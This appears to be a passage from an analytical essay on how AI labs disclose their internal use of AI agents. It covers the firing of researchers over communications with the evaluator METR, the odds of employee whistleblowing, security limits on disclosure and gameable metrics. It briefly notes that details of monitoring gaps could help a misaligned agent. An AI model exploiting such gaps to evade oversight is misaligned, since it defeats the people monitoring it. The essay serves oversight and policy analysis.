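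OpenAI says an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what they had done. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and says he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the researchers say in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also say they fear that the way the company talked about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

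The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But other employees have to decide what to tell outsiders without knowing what was allowed, and a cautious person will share much less than they could.

Small changes in how cautious employees are could greatly affect whether outsiders find out. Suppose 100 employees know that AI has been making a decision reserved for people, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider within a year. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 0.5%, the chance that at least one tells falls to 39%.

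When AI agents do the research and check each other's work, fewer people can also notice who made a decision. If only 20 employees knew, each with the original 2% chance of speaking out, the chance of exposure would be 33%. A fully automated research project might need hardly any people who could reveal it, unlike the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Many employees are willing to take a public position. Pistillo and colleagues cite an open statement on pacing AI development that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. But signing a statement of opinion doesn't reveal secrets, so we can infer little from it about how many of them would report a breach.

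### The case against disclosure

According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. The second reason goes beyond an ordinary trade-secret claim, because someone who worries about a race to automate AI research should also worry about publishing instructions for it.

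Security also limits what a company can disclose. An exact account of which agents can start which experiments, and of what the monitoring software misses, would help a hacker and perhaps a misaligned agent. Weapons inspections involve the same trade-off between transparency and security.

Both objections are strong against publishing everything but much weaker against showing it to an evaluator or a government office that must keep it secret. They hardly apply to a list of reserved decisions, since a rival would learn nothing from it about how to train a model. The amount of computing power that agents control is more sensitive, but a company could publish a range and show an auditor the exact figure.

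Misleading numbers are a more serious problem, because secrecy rules can't fix them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's progress was about 2 times faster. Both estimates could be honest, since people can finish their own tasks quickly and still wait for a training run. METR's benchmark analysis gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

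Companies also measure different things. Anthropic publishes the share of work that AI leads. OpenAI reports 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work, and how often agents succeed at various tasks, but not what share of the work agents lead. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has delegated more. A company that publishes an alarming number may look worse than one that publishes none. This is a reason to adopt a common standard, but it also gives each company a reason to resist one until the others agree.

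Companies could game a standard. If regulators treated a high share of AI-led work as a warning, a company could lower that share by having people make small, pointless interventions in each task. The underlying records, such as who proposed a training run, who approved it and how long they took, are harder to manipulate than a percentage. But companies would be especially reluctant to publish those records, so the public would probably have to trust an evaluator's account of them.
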